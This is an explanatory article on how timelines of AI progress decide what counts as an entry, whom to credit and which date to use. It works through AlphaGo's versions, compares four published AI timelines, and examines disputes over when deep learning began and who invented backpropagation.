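# Timelines of AI Progress: How Models and Milestones Are Chosen, Credited and Dated

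## What a timeline of AI progress records

A timeline of AI progress lists systems, achievements or events in artificial intelligence by date, so readers can see how quickly one followed another.

Several kinds of record track AI progress. Written timelines list events that editors chose, usually without a fixed rule. Model databases are tables of AI systems with stated rules for inclusion and the same fields in every row. Researchers count the rows by year or fit growth rates to them. Release records show when developers released new systems, and new versions of old ones, to users. Capability charts plot test scores against dates. Surveys, bets and forecasting questions specify a milestone in advance and leave its date open. Registers of discoveries list scientific and mathematical results that people credit to AI.

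### Basic terms

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that no programmer wrote in by hand. During training, a computer sets these numbers by working through examples or its own trial runs, adjusting them a little each time to improve the results. For example, the London company DeepMind built a program called AlphaGo to play the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training one of AlphaGo's networks to predict a human player's next move. The training used about 28 million positions from games between strong human players and took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

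A version is one trained state of a model, or one variant of its design, that its makers treat as distinct. Two versions can share a name and most of their code but differ greatly in strength.

A model is released when people outside the developer can use it. A famous system may hardly be released at all. DeepMind's papers give dates for AlphaGo's matches, but the closest it came to a public release was a teaching tool. According to Timelines' *Timeline of AlphaGo*, DeepMind put the tool on its website in December 2017, with one version's estimated winning rates for 6,000 Go openings.

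A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. The state of the art is the best result on a task up to a given date, so the phrase means little without the date. When DeepMind submitted its first AlphaGo paper, the best program from any other group predicted 44.4% of expert Go moves, and DeepMind's network predicted 57.0%. A later paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, reported 60.4%.

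Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a developer does not publish the figure, others estimate it. Epoch AI's *Records*, the field guide to that research group's database of models, gives two estimates for Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. Multiplying chip-hours by chip speed, with an assumed 40% utilisation, gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six, gives 8.4 × 10²³. Both methods are reasonable, and their results differ by about 9%.

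A milestone is an event or system that the person compiling a timeline judges important enough to mark a step in AI progress. No feature of the event or system makes it a milestone without that judgment.

### Four decisions behind every entry

Whoever adds a line to a chronology makes four decisions, often without noticing:

1. What counts as one entry: a project, a model, a version, or a single training run?
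2. Which entries qualify for the list?
3. Who gets the credit: a person, a team, a company, a country?
4. Which date goes in the date column?

AlphaGo is a good case to take through all four, because DeepMind documented it well and hardly anyone disputes what happened.

Go players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every possible sequence of moves. AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search. A policy network picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated from the position alone who would win. The program followed many lines of play and scored each by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. It then played the move it had explored most.

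### One entry or five

DeepMind's own papers do not settle how many AlphaGos there were. In their manuscript on AlphaGo Zero, the last version, Silver and colleagues refer to "three distinct versions" but then list four: AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The first two are named after the players they beat. The researchers also trained Zero twice from random starting values, once for about three days and once for about 40 days with a larger network, which brings the number of trained systems to five.

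| System | Best-known result | Date of result | DeepMind's paper | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | October 2015 | January 2016 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 | October 2017 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | January 2017 | October 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | By October 2017 | October 2017 | – |
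| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | By October 2017 | October 2017 | 5,185 |

A single entry for AlphaGo suits a general history, because it was one project with one name and largely one team. Two entries, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero, mark the change that mattered most to researchers. AlphaGo Fan learned from human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, with a single network and no simulated playouts. Five entries suit someone studying training runs, and they keep results attached to the right system. For example, the famous 100–0 score belongs to the three-day run of AlphaGo Zero, which readers could easily miss in a merged entry.

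A compiler could add still more entries. In 2015 AlphaGo ran in two set-ups, one on a single machine and one across 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and the larger won 77% of its games against the smaller. In December 2017 *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised Zero's method into AlphaZero, which could be listed as either a sixth entry or the start of another family. A stated rule helps compilers make these choices. Under the rule in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, they prefer whichever of several related models used the most compute and add others only if they are notable in their own right. That rule would favour Zero's 40-day run over its three-day run.

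### Which of them qualify

A timeline of first victories over humans would include AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. A timeline of new methods would include Fan and Zero but not Lee, which Silver and colleagues describe as similar to Fan in most regards. A timeline of playing strength would include Fan, Lee, Master and the longer Zero run, since each was stronger than the one before.

DeepMind did not publish a technical description of AlphaGo Lee or AlphaGo Master until October 2017. Throughout 2016, a timeline that required one for every entry would have included the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion but not the one that beat Lee Sedol, even though he was a far stronger player and his defeat was much bigger news.

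Rules can also exclude whole classes of system. Epoch AI admits only models with a learning component. Popular histories of AI regularly include Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a strict reading of Epoch's rule could exclude it because it relied on an evaluation function that people had crafted by hand.

### Who gets the credit

The 2016 paper has twenty authors. Eighteen list their affiliation as Google DeepMind in London, and two, John Nham and Ilya Sutskever, list Google in Mountain View, California. Google had acquired DeepMind, a British company, in 2014. The paper could therefore be credited to DeepMind or Google, and to Britain, the United States or both. None of these choices is a mistake, but they produce different national totals.

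Even the name is unstable. The London office appears as "Google DeepMind" on the 2016 paper and as plain "DeepMind", at the same address, on the Zero manuscript. Someone who tallied rows by exact name would find two developers. (The Zero manuscript also lists Fan Hui, the professional who lost in 2015, among its authors.)

Credit for the ideas behind AlphaGo extends to still more people. Silver and colleagues call Monte Carlo tree search, which explores moves through simulated games, the previous major breakthrough in computer Go. They cite 2006 papers on it by Rémi Coulom and by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. A timeline of methods might well list that work separately and treat AlphaGo as a later system that combined it with other methods.

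### Three dates for one sentence

Suppose the entry is to read "computers beat professionals at Go". DeepMind's papers and posts support three dates for it.

The earliest date is October 2015. Silver and colleagues date the formal match with Fan Hui to 5–9 October and give the score as 5–0. Only a small circle knew about it. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, the referee, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, recalls having to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the event was. There were ten games, five formal ones in the mornings and five faster ones in the afternoons. The players had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. Fan Hui won two of the afternoon games. Manning also puts AlphaGo's margin in the first formal game at 1.5 points, while the paper gives 2.5. The difference doesn't affect the result, but it shows that even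 people who were in the room can report small facts differently.

The result became public in January 2016. *Nature* received the paper on 11 November 2015 and accepted it on 5 January. Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go* dates the paper's publication to 27 January, while the printed issue of *Nature* is dated 28 January.

Fan Hui held the professional rank of 2 dan, on a scale that runs to 9. Manning reports that Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, was impressed by AlphaGo's games against him but still doubted that it could take on the world's best. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March, secured the match on 12 March and finished 4–1 on 15 March. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) later called AlphaGo the first program to defeat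 a world champion, a claim based on the match against Lee Sedol.

So the date depends on the exact wording. October 2015 is right for the first win over a professional, January 2016 for the first public evidence of one, and March 2016 for the first win over a player of the top rank. Looser wording would give an even earlier date. Silver and colleagues limit their "first" to games on the full-sized board without handicap. The handicap limit matters because in 2012 a program called Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki after starting with four or five extra stones on the board.

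Some published dates are wrong. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but ITPro's *AlphaGo emerges victorious in human vs AI Go battle* (2016) puts the match in December 2015. Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* puts it in January, the month the result was announced, although the same magazine had earlier given October. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo* puts the program's 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in March, but they played in May. A compiler working from secondary accounts can repeat any of these errors.

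### What people use the lists for

Teaching is the oldest use of these timelines and the one least affected by small dating errors. A student loses little if AlphaGo's entry is three months off, but does depend on the compiler's choice of what to include. Work of this kind also draws on databases, and Epoch AI lists Our World in Data's brief history of artificial intelligence among the projects that use its database.

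Measurements of pace are far more sensitive to the choice of dates, as the ratings in the table show. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win; on DeepMind's scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Playing strength rose 2,041 points between Fan and Zero. If both are dated by publication, that rise took just under 21 months, or about 99 points a month. If Fan is dated by its match instead, the pace falls to about 84 points a month.

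Now add Lee and Master, dated by their games. The curve changes shape: roughly 115 points a month from Fan to Lee and again from Lee to Master, then only about 35 a month from Master to Zero. That looks like a sharp slowdown in 2017. But Zero never played a public match, so its date is the date of an announcement, and the 40-day run must have ended some time before. Had it ended around the end of March 2017, Zero would sit on the earlier line and there would be no slowdown to explain. (The ratings come from DeepMind's internal tournament, and the hardware changed between versions, so none of these figures is a clean measure of better methods.)

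Comparisons between countries and companies depend on who is credited with each model, since AlphaGo can be counted as British or American, and just as much on which models are included. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute in Chinese models, it dropped its usual requirement that a model be notable, because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it. Keeping the requirement would have produced an unrepresentative sample of what Chinese developers built.

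Forecasters use chronologies to extend past trends and to check old predictions against what happened. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists studying trends in the future of AI among the purposes of its data. The 2016 AlphaGo paper describes a win over a professional as something people had thought was at least a decade away. Science News reported that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said at the press conference that many researchers had expected to wait another five or ten years for a computer to beat a *top* player. AlphaGo's wins over a professional and a top player came five months apart, so a forecaster's error depends on which event the forecaster had in mind.

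A reader can therefore test each kind of chronology by asking whether its conclusion would hold under another reasonable choice of entries, credit or dates. For AlphaGo, October and January are both reasonable dates, but ITPro's December is not. The claim that a program had beaten a professional on even terms by the spring of 2016 holds under every reasonable choice, but the claim that computer Go slowed down in 2017 depends on one date in one row.

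## Written timelines and how their entries are chosen

Readers can debate each choice about AlphaGo's entries, credit and dates because the choices are few and the facts are public. The editors of a written timeline make hundreds of such choices and rarely explain them. Four timelines show how much editors' methods differ. Volunteers edit two of them on Wikipedia, one on artificial intelligence in general and one on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. One consultant, Alan Thompson, keeps the third, *Timeline of AI and language models* (2026), on his website LifeArchitect. Globaïa, an organisation that maps human influence on the planet, produces the fourth, *Artificial Intelligence Timeline*, which held 529 events in April 2026.

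| Timeline | Compiler | First entry | Stated scope | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, AI | Volunteers | Greek myths of artificial beings | None beyond the title | Anyone, at any time; latest event November 2026 |
| Wikipedia, machine learning | Volunteers | Bayes's essay on probability, 1763 | "Major" events in the field | Marked as out of date since August 2021; latest row 2024 |
| Thompson | One person | A lecture by Alan Turing, 1947 | Language and multimodal models since 2020, mostly Western | New models as they appear; latest row September 2026 |
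| Globaïa | An organisation | Tic-tac-toe, about 1300 BC | "Key events" from antiquity to projected milestones | Numbered versions; 1.2.0 dates from April 2026 |

None of the four has a rule that would give two people the same list if they applied it separately. Thompson comes closest, and he alone tells readers what he mostly leaves out. His scope explains why his timeline has nothing between ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It doesn't explain why one of his 2021 entries is a video series he made himself.

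People add rows to Wikipedia's AI timeline when they think of them. Four rows record first workshops on AI and the environment or sustainability, held between 1994 and 2011, but there are none for 2021. Wikipedia's separate list for 2021 has five events, including the preview of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the publication of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

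Globaïa names four sources for its timeline: an earlier compilation of its own, Epoch AI, Our World in Data and Wikipedia's AI timeline. Some of these already overlapped, since Our World in Data's brief history of AI uses Epoch AI's database. When an event appears in both Globaïa's list and Wikipedia's, both entries may reflect the same editor's judgment. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence*, the page that introduces the timeline, presents AI as a "planetary force", and the list accordingly includes rows on data-centre electricity and chip exports as well as models.

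### Dates with warning flags

Globaïa's is the only one of the four timelines that marks doubtful dates. It places each event on the time axis by decimal year and also gives many events a calendar date, usually from Wikidata or Wikipedia. If the two dates fall in different years, it flags the event for review.

The flags are of limited use. At least 18 events from 2012 to 2017 have one, and 14 of those look like rounding errors. For example, AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, is listed at 2012.75, which rounds up to 2013 and so conflicts with the correct date of 30 September 2012. The other four are real disagreements, and in at least one of them the "verified" date is wrong. An open letter of January 2015 on making AI beneficial has the date of a related paper that appeared in February 2016. AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in December 2017,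 has a calendar date of January 2018 but no flag.

### How far the four agree

This comparison of the lists covers 2012 to 2017 and 2025. Two rows match if they describe the same event (a system, paper, letter or meeting), even if the wording or date differs. A row that covers two events can match on either. Repeats count once, because Globaïa has two rows each for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and the 2025 Paris AI summit. The comparison leaves out a Wikipedia row on phone assistants, dated 2011–2014, because it starts before 2012. Globaïa's totals below are minimums, so a few more matches are possible.

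| Appears in | 2012–2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1: the Transformer | 0 |
| Three | 2: AlexNet, word2vec | 0 |
| Two | 8: AlphaGo v Fan Hui, AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, AlphaZero, generative adversarial networks, ResNet, the poker program Libratus, the January 2015 open letter, the Asilomar conference on AI safety | 9: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4, Claude 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, the Paris summit |
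| Wikipedia AI only | 7: a disaster-robot contest, the image learner NEIL, a letter against autonomous weapons, AlphaGo v Ke Jie, a computer proof about Pythagorean triples, a bot for the video game Dota 2, Google Lens | 5: Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, a planned data centre in France, Amazon's delivery robots, a row of three product launches, an appeal by the Pope |
| Wikipedia machine learning only | 3: a Google network that learned to recognise cats, Facebook's face recogniser DeepFace, Google's prediction platform Sibyl | 0 |
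| Thompson only | 0 | 15: 13 models, such as Grok-3, Qwen3 and Claude Opus 4.5, plus a US government dataset and a finding on data-centre construction |
| Globaïa only | 71, including the programming library TensorFlow, Tay and the film *Her* | 21, including the coding tool Claude Code, US export rules and two stages of the EU's AI Act |
| Different events | 92 | 50 |

Only the Transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use, appears in every list. But Thompson dates it to August and Globaïa to June, when the paper appeared online. AlexNet and word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers that capture some of their meaning, appear in almost as many lists. Two other shared events are also methods: generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other, and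 ResNet, a way to train much deeper networks.

A few entries could be matched differently across the timelines. Wikipedia's machine-learning timeline has one AlphaGo row, dated 2016, for the first win over a professional without a handicap. That win was against Fan Hui, so the row matches the 2015 Fan Hui row in the AI timeline. Globaïa's row is about Lee Sedol. If AlphaGo and AlphaZero count as one project, the period has 89 events instead of 92, and nine of them are shared instead of eleven. The match for the disaster-robot contest is also debatable, because Wikipedia lists the 2013 trials and Globaïa lists the 2015 finals.

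Either way, only 10–12% of the events for 2012–2017 appear in more than one list, mostly because Globaïa includes so much. Nine of its 81 events for those years are novels, films, television series or video games. By contrast, 11 of the 18 rows in Wikipedia's AI timeline also appear in another list.

Globaïa's own grades help here too. It rates every event major, notable or minor. Of the 16 it rates major in those six years, eight appear in at least one other timeline. Of the other 65, just two do. So the compilers share a short core of events and disagree about nearly everything below it. (The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, given that Globaïa drew on Wikipedia, and that everyone involved already knew what AlexNet and the Transformer had led to.)

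There is no such core for 2025. Wikipedia's AI timeline has six rows for the year, and none mentions DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5, or any Claude or Gemini model. Wikipedia's machine-learning timeline has no rows for that year.

Thompson and Globaïa agree much more when only models and AI products are compared. Globaïa lists 11 of these for 2025, and Thompson lists eight of them for that year. Thompson lists a ninth, OpenAI's o3, under December 2024, when OpenAI announced it. Globaïa places o3 in April 2025, when OpenAI released it, but gives it a calendar date of 31 January. Counting o3 as a match raises the overlap to nine out of 11. Much of the apparent disagreement about 2025 is therefore about what belongs in a timeline of AI, and much less of it is about which models mattered.

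### What changes with hindsight

Two copies of Thompson's timeline from 2026 show how little a compiler may revise. Between the *Timeline of AI and language models* of 1 May and the copy of 28 November, he added five models, all released in 2026. Every row up to the end of 2025 stayed the same. (So did the footer, which gives 11 January 2026 as the date of the last update in both copies.)

Earlier rows had changed, however, as Thompson's notes on two of them show. Under November 2024 he lists a finding that AI-generated articles had come to outnumber human-written ones, but he notes that it was published in November 2025, so he must have added the row later. Likewise, a row for September 2025, on data-centre construction overtaking office construction, rests on a finding published in February 2026. Without the notes, it would look as though people knew of these findings at the time.

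Editors also include some papers because of what they later led to. Globaïa lists a 2014 machine translation paper that introduced "attention", a way for a network to focus on the relevant parts of a sentence, and describes the idea as "the conceptual seed of the Transformer". It includes a 2017 paper on using human preferences to train programs because developers later used the method on chatbots. Both are good reasons, but editors could not have given them when the papers came out.

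Hindsight can also lower a paper's rating. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed capsule networks as an alternative to the standard design for image recognition. Globaïa rates them minor and notes that they did not displace the older design. A list written in 2017 might well have rated them above the preference paper. Such a timeline is far too tidy to show how research felt to the people doing it, since each step leads to the next and few of the wrong turnings appear.

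Very recent events have the opposite problem, because nobody has sorted them yet. Globaïa's list has one row for the Transformer, on which DeepSeek-R1 is built, but four for R1 itself: two for its release in January 2025, one for the fall in Nvidia's share price that followed, and one for an essay about R1 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### What rarely gets a row

Timelines include failures that were spectacular or that cost the field its funding. Wikipedia's AI timeline lists the critical 1966 report that stopped much work on machine translation, and the 1973 Lighthill report, after which the British government withdrew support from most university AI research. Globaïa includes the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft shut down within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving test car in 2018.

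Wikipedia's timeline includes two projects that faded, but it has no row for how either one ended. It has a row for the start of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in 1982 and one for Cog, a 1993 attempt at MIT to build a humanoid robot child in five years.

Predictions also go out of date. In May 2026, Thompson's timeline included a projection that the combined output of all AI labs would surpass human output in June. The entry was still there in late November, still labelled "projected". The May and November copies both end with DeepSeek's R2 as a forthcoming model, although DeepSeek had released a different model, V4, in April. Compilers add new events, but they have little reason to go back and record that a predicted one didn't happen.

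Gradual improvement is hard to list because it has no specific date. Robots got steadily better at walking for years, but Globaïa represents this with only three videos of Boston Dynamics' robot Atlas, from 2016 to 2018. Machine translation has a row for 2016, when Google switched its service to a neural network and cut errors by around 60% on several language pairs. The editors could date that switch, but they would probably have left out the same improvement if it had come through small updates over five years.

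Language and country also affect which entries are chosen. All four timelines are in English. For the years since 2012, Wikipedia's AI timeline has only one row for a system built in China, a reading-comprehension program from Alibaba in 2018. Thompson warns that he focuses less on China, and his coverage of it varies from year to year. Chinese developers have five of his 15 rows for 2021, none of his 12 for 2022 and four of his 23 for 2025. A reader who missed the warning could mistake the gap in 2022 for a temporary collapse in Chinese AI research.

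### What a list of events does well

Written timelines can include events that belong in a history of AI but don't fit in a table of models, with its columns for details such as training compute and benchmark scores. One example is the 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software used in US courts wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

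Written timelines also show the order of events. Wikipedia's rows for 2022 and 2023 start with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Artists sued three makers and users of image generators in January 2023, more than a thousand people signed a call for a six-month pause in March, and governments held the first global AI safety summit in November. This order rules out some causal explanations, such as the summit prompting the call for a pause, but it doesn't prove that one event caused the next.

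### Why entries per year do not measure pace

It is tempting to count the rows and read the total as speed. Here are two of the timelines year by year, without projected entries:

| Year | Wikipedia, AI | Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8 | 1 |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 4 | 4 |
| 2021 | 0 | 15 |
| 2022 | 3 | 12 |
| 2023 | 16 | 12 |
| 2024 | 9 | 17 |
| 2025 | 6 | 23 |
| 2026, to late November | 19 | 11 |

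From 2023 to 2025, the number of entries per year falls by more than half in Wikipedia's timeline and nearly doubles in Thompson's. Neither number measures the pace of AI. Only four of Wikipedia's 16 entries for 2023 are about new models. Another four are about lawsuits, and five are about open letters, political meetings or government action, so the 2023 peak mostly reflects the public reaction to ChatGPT.

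The timelines differ widely in how many rows they have for 2025 compared with their yearly averages for 2012–2017. Wikipedia's AI timeline has twice as many, Globaïa's has about 2.3 times as many, and Thompson's has 138 times as many. Wikipedia's machine-learning timeline has no rows for 2025.

Wikipedia's 19 rows for 2026 show how such numbers come about. Fourteen are dated between 25 May and 15 July, and many are based on a single news report. One, dated 10 June, describes a test of autonomous drones from two years earlier. The most likely explanation is that one or two people were adding news stories during those weeks.

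The rows also differ in how much they cover. One row covers only the White House's request that OpenAI slow the release of a model, while another covers several mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

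## Historical evidence on who came first and when an era began

AlexNet is one of the few entries that several written timelines share, and many people date the deep learning era from it. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, each working on the output of the one before. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs, in September 2012. Most of what made it work was already in use by then, so the right year for the start of the era depends on whether an era begins when a method first succeeds or when most of a field adopts it.

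### Deep learning: 2010 or 2012?

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) chose 2010 as the boundary year for comparing earlier and later models, though they think the question is open to reasonable debate. AlexNet was large, learned on graphics chips, and clearly beat older methods, but they found earlier examples of each of these features.

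Graphics chips (GPUs) do many small calculations at once, which suits neural networks. One group described their value for machine learning in 2005, and by 2006 another was using them to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image. Networks of similar depth also came before AlexNet. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, built networks with up to nine hidden layers, the layers between input and output. Sevilla and colleagues count eight in AlexNet.

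Cireşan's networks also won contests. Schmidhuber (2022) lists the results in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, though he led the team and admits that writing its history seems to imply a conflict of interest. In 2010 one of the team's deep networks set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. A convolutional network called DanNet then won four contests in a row, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, dividing images into regions, and medical images. The fourth win came on 10 September 2012, twenty days before the ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber puts DanNet's improvement in the traffic-sign contest at 68.0% and AlexNet's on ImageNet at 41.4%.

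Sevilla and colleagues conclude that speech recognition researchers were already convinced of the value of deep networks before AlexNet won anything. Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton led a 2009 workshop that called for deep networks, and in 2012 four leading speech laboratories set out their shared view that such networks would bring major advances. These two events are some of the best evidence against dating the era from AlexNet, and Hinton, whose group at Toronto built AlexNet, took part in both.

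The case for 2012 starts with the difficulty of the task. MNIST has ten digits, while the ImageNet contest used photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Vision researchers had long relied on features designed by hand. A 41.4% improvement on these photographs made it hard to argue that the new approach worked only on small, tidy pictures. Other groups took up the approach, and in 2015 ResNet won the same contest.

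Schmidhuber's own account supports this case. He writes that before 2010 many researchers thought deep networks needed a preliminary stage of training without labelled examples. A reviewer called his team's MNIST result a "wake-up call", which suggests that the field had not yet taken notice.

So 2010 is a good date for the first strong results in image recognition, and 2012 for the change in what most vision researchers did. The choice hardly affects Sevilla and colleagues' growth rates, since only seven of their models fall between the two boundaries. It does affect the credit, because 2010 favours a Swiss laboratory and 2012 a Canadian one. (Even the gap between DanNet and AlexNet is easy to get wrong. Schmidhuber's text puts AlexNet's win five months after a July 2012 paper on DanNet, but his table dates the contest to September.)

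### Who discovered backpropagation?

DanNet and AlexNet both learned by backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. To train a network, a program must find out whether a small increase in each weight, the adjustable strength of a connection, would raise or lower the network's error. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight in a single pass from the output back to the input.

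Take a tiny network with an input *x*, one hidden unit *h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*) and an output *y* = *w*₂*h*, which ought to equal a target *t*. If the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², the chain rule of calculus gives:

- d*E*/d*w*₂ = (*y* − *t*) × *h*
- d*E*/d*w*₁ = (*y* − *t*) × *w*₂ × *f*′(*w*₁*x*) × *x*

The term (*y* − *t*) appears in both lines, so the program calculates it once and passes it back. In a large network, reusing terms like this saves an enormous amount of calculation. The second line also uses *f*′, the slope of *f*. Early researchers mostly used units that jumped straight from 0 to 1. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the method can't adjust *w*₁.

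| Date | Person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Henry Kelley | A precursor in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | The general method, in a Finnish master's thesis |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | A Harvard thesis that used it for political forecasting |
| 1981 or 1982 | Werbos | Its application to neural networks |
| 1982 | David Rumelhart | An independent rediscovery |
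| 1985 | David Parker; Yann LeCun | Related work |
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams | The paper in *Nature* that made it popular |

Two of these dates vary by source. Schmidhuber's 2022 history dates Werbos's application of backpropagation to 1982, but his *Who invented backpropagation?* gives 1981, probably because the conference took place a year before its proceedings were printed. Schmidhuber dates Parker's work to 1985, while the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg dates it to 1982.

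Linnainmaa's place in the table depends on what counts as publishing. Schmidhuber treats the 1970 thesis as the first publication. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, calls it unpublished and finds that almost nobody cited it before the 2010s. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations, not neural networks. Liu therefore gives him "priority but no paternity", meaning that he was first but later neural-network researchers didn't get the method from him.

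Liu credits Werbos with both priority and paternity for backpropagation. Werbos had the idea around 1971, and by his own account his Harvard committee first doubted that it would work and later found it too trivial for a doctorate. He asked Grossberg for support, and Grossberg told him that the work was either already done or wrong. Much of this story comes from an interview Werbos gave some twenty years later, though the 1974 thesis isn't in doubt. His paternity is less certain than his priority, because although Liu writes that neural-network researchers quickly took up Werbos's work after 1982, Rumelhart said he had known nothing about it.

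When Rumelhart showed Hinton backpropagation in 1982, Hinton argued that it would get stuck on poor solutions and went back to Boltzmann machines, a kind of network he found more elegant. After more than a year of trying to make those work well, he spent a weekend programming backpropagation. He nearly gave up on it again because the hidden units hadn't learned the code he expected, but then he checked the error and found that it was zero.

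### Schmidhuber's objections to the prizes

Hinton won the Honda Prize in 2019, and Schmidhuber published a long critique of the award the following spring. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Schmidhuber found six false or misleading attributions in the prize's press release, including one crediting Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton replied on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 paper had missed those earlier inventors. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said this demonstration had made it popular.

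Schmidhuber and Hinton disagree less about the history than their tone suggests. Schmidhuber accepts that the 1986 paper helped to popularise the method. He had written in 2015 that inventors should get credit for inventing and popularisers for popularising, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so once they find out. Hinton did so in his reply. Schmidhuber still complains that Hinton and others left out the earlier work even in later surveys. He also argues that Shun-ichi Amari and a student had trained a network to learn internal representations in the late 1960s, using a more general and usually less efficient method. If so, Hinton's demonstration was important but not the first.

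Prize announcements can obscure who came first even when every statement in them is true. The University of Toronto wrote that Hinton and his collaborators developed a breakthrough approach in 1986 "based on the backpropagation algorithm". A hurried reader could easily think they had developed the algorithm itself.

The argument grew harsher after October 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Science News' *The discovery of tools key to machine learning* (2024) says the award was for "foundational discoveries and inventions" behind machine learning with neural networks. In Thomas Bradford's mailing-list thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" of work from Ukraine and Japan. Dates alone can't support that charge, since plagiarism requires knowing about the earlier work. Schmidhuber himself allows that the copying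 may at first have been unintentional. His point about the name "Hopfield network" is easier to check. His *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* traces the network to a learning network that Amari published in 1972.

Like Schmidhuber, Grossberg objects. His *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* lists Amari, Werbos and Parker among those who had backpropagation before Hinton. Grossberg had himself sent Werbos away earlier. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton described the Nobel Prize as recognition of a large community and named Rumelhart as one of his two main mentors.

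### Four meanings of "first"

People in these disputes often use "first" in different senses. Someone can be the first to conceive an idea, to publish it, to make it work, or to make it influential. For the two inventions above, the dates come out like this:

| First to… | Backpropagation | Convolutional networks on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Conceive it | By 1970, Linnainmaa; about 1971, Werbos | By 2006 |
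| Publish it | 1970 as a thesis; 1976 in English; 1981 or 1982 for neural networks | 2006 |
| Make it work | 1974 on political data; by 1983 in neural networks | 2011, if the test is winning a contest |
| Make it influential | 1986 | 2012 |

A timeline that dates some entries by publication and others by influence gives a false idea of pace. Schmidhuber writes that the field took four decades to accept backpropagation, published in 1970, as a method for training deep networks. That is a fair measure of the delay between publication and wide use. But a list that puts backpropagation at 1970 and AlexNet at 2012 compares a publication date with a date of influence, and shows a gap of 42 years. If both are dated by influence, backpropagation moves to 1986 and the gap is 26 years.

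It is hardest to date when someone conceived an idea, because the answer depends on how alike two ideas must be. Five neural-network methods and designs from 2012 to 2017 appear in more than one of the written timelines, and Schmidhuber names forerunners from his own group for four of them:

- **AlexNet (2012):** DanNet, from 2011.
- **Generative adversarial networks (2014):** a pair of competing networks from 1990.
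- **ResNet (December 2015):** Highway Net, from May 2015.
- **The Transformer (2017):** "fast weight programmers", from 1991.

These claims about who came first vary in strength. DanNet and AlexNet did similar tasks in a similar way about a year apart. The 1990 system paired a network that chose actions with one that predicted their results, and Schmidhuber links it to generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, by treating them as a special case of it.

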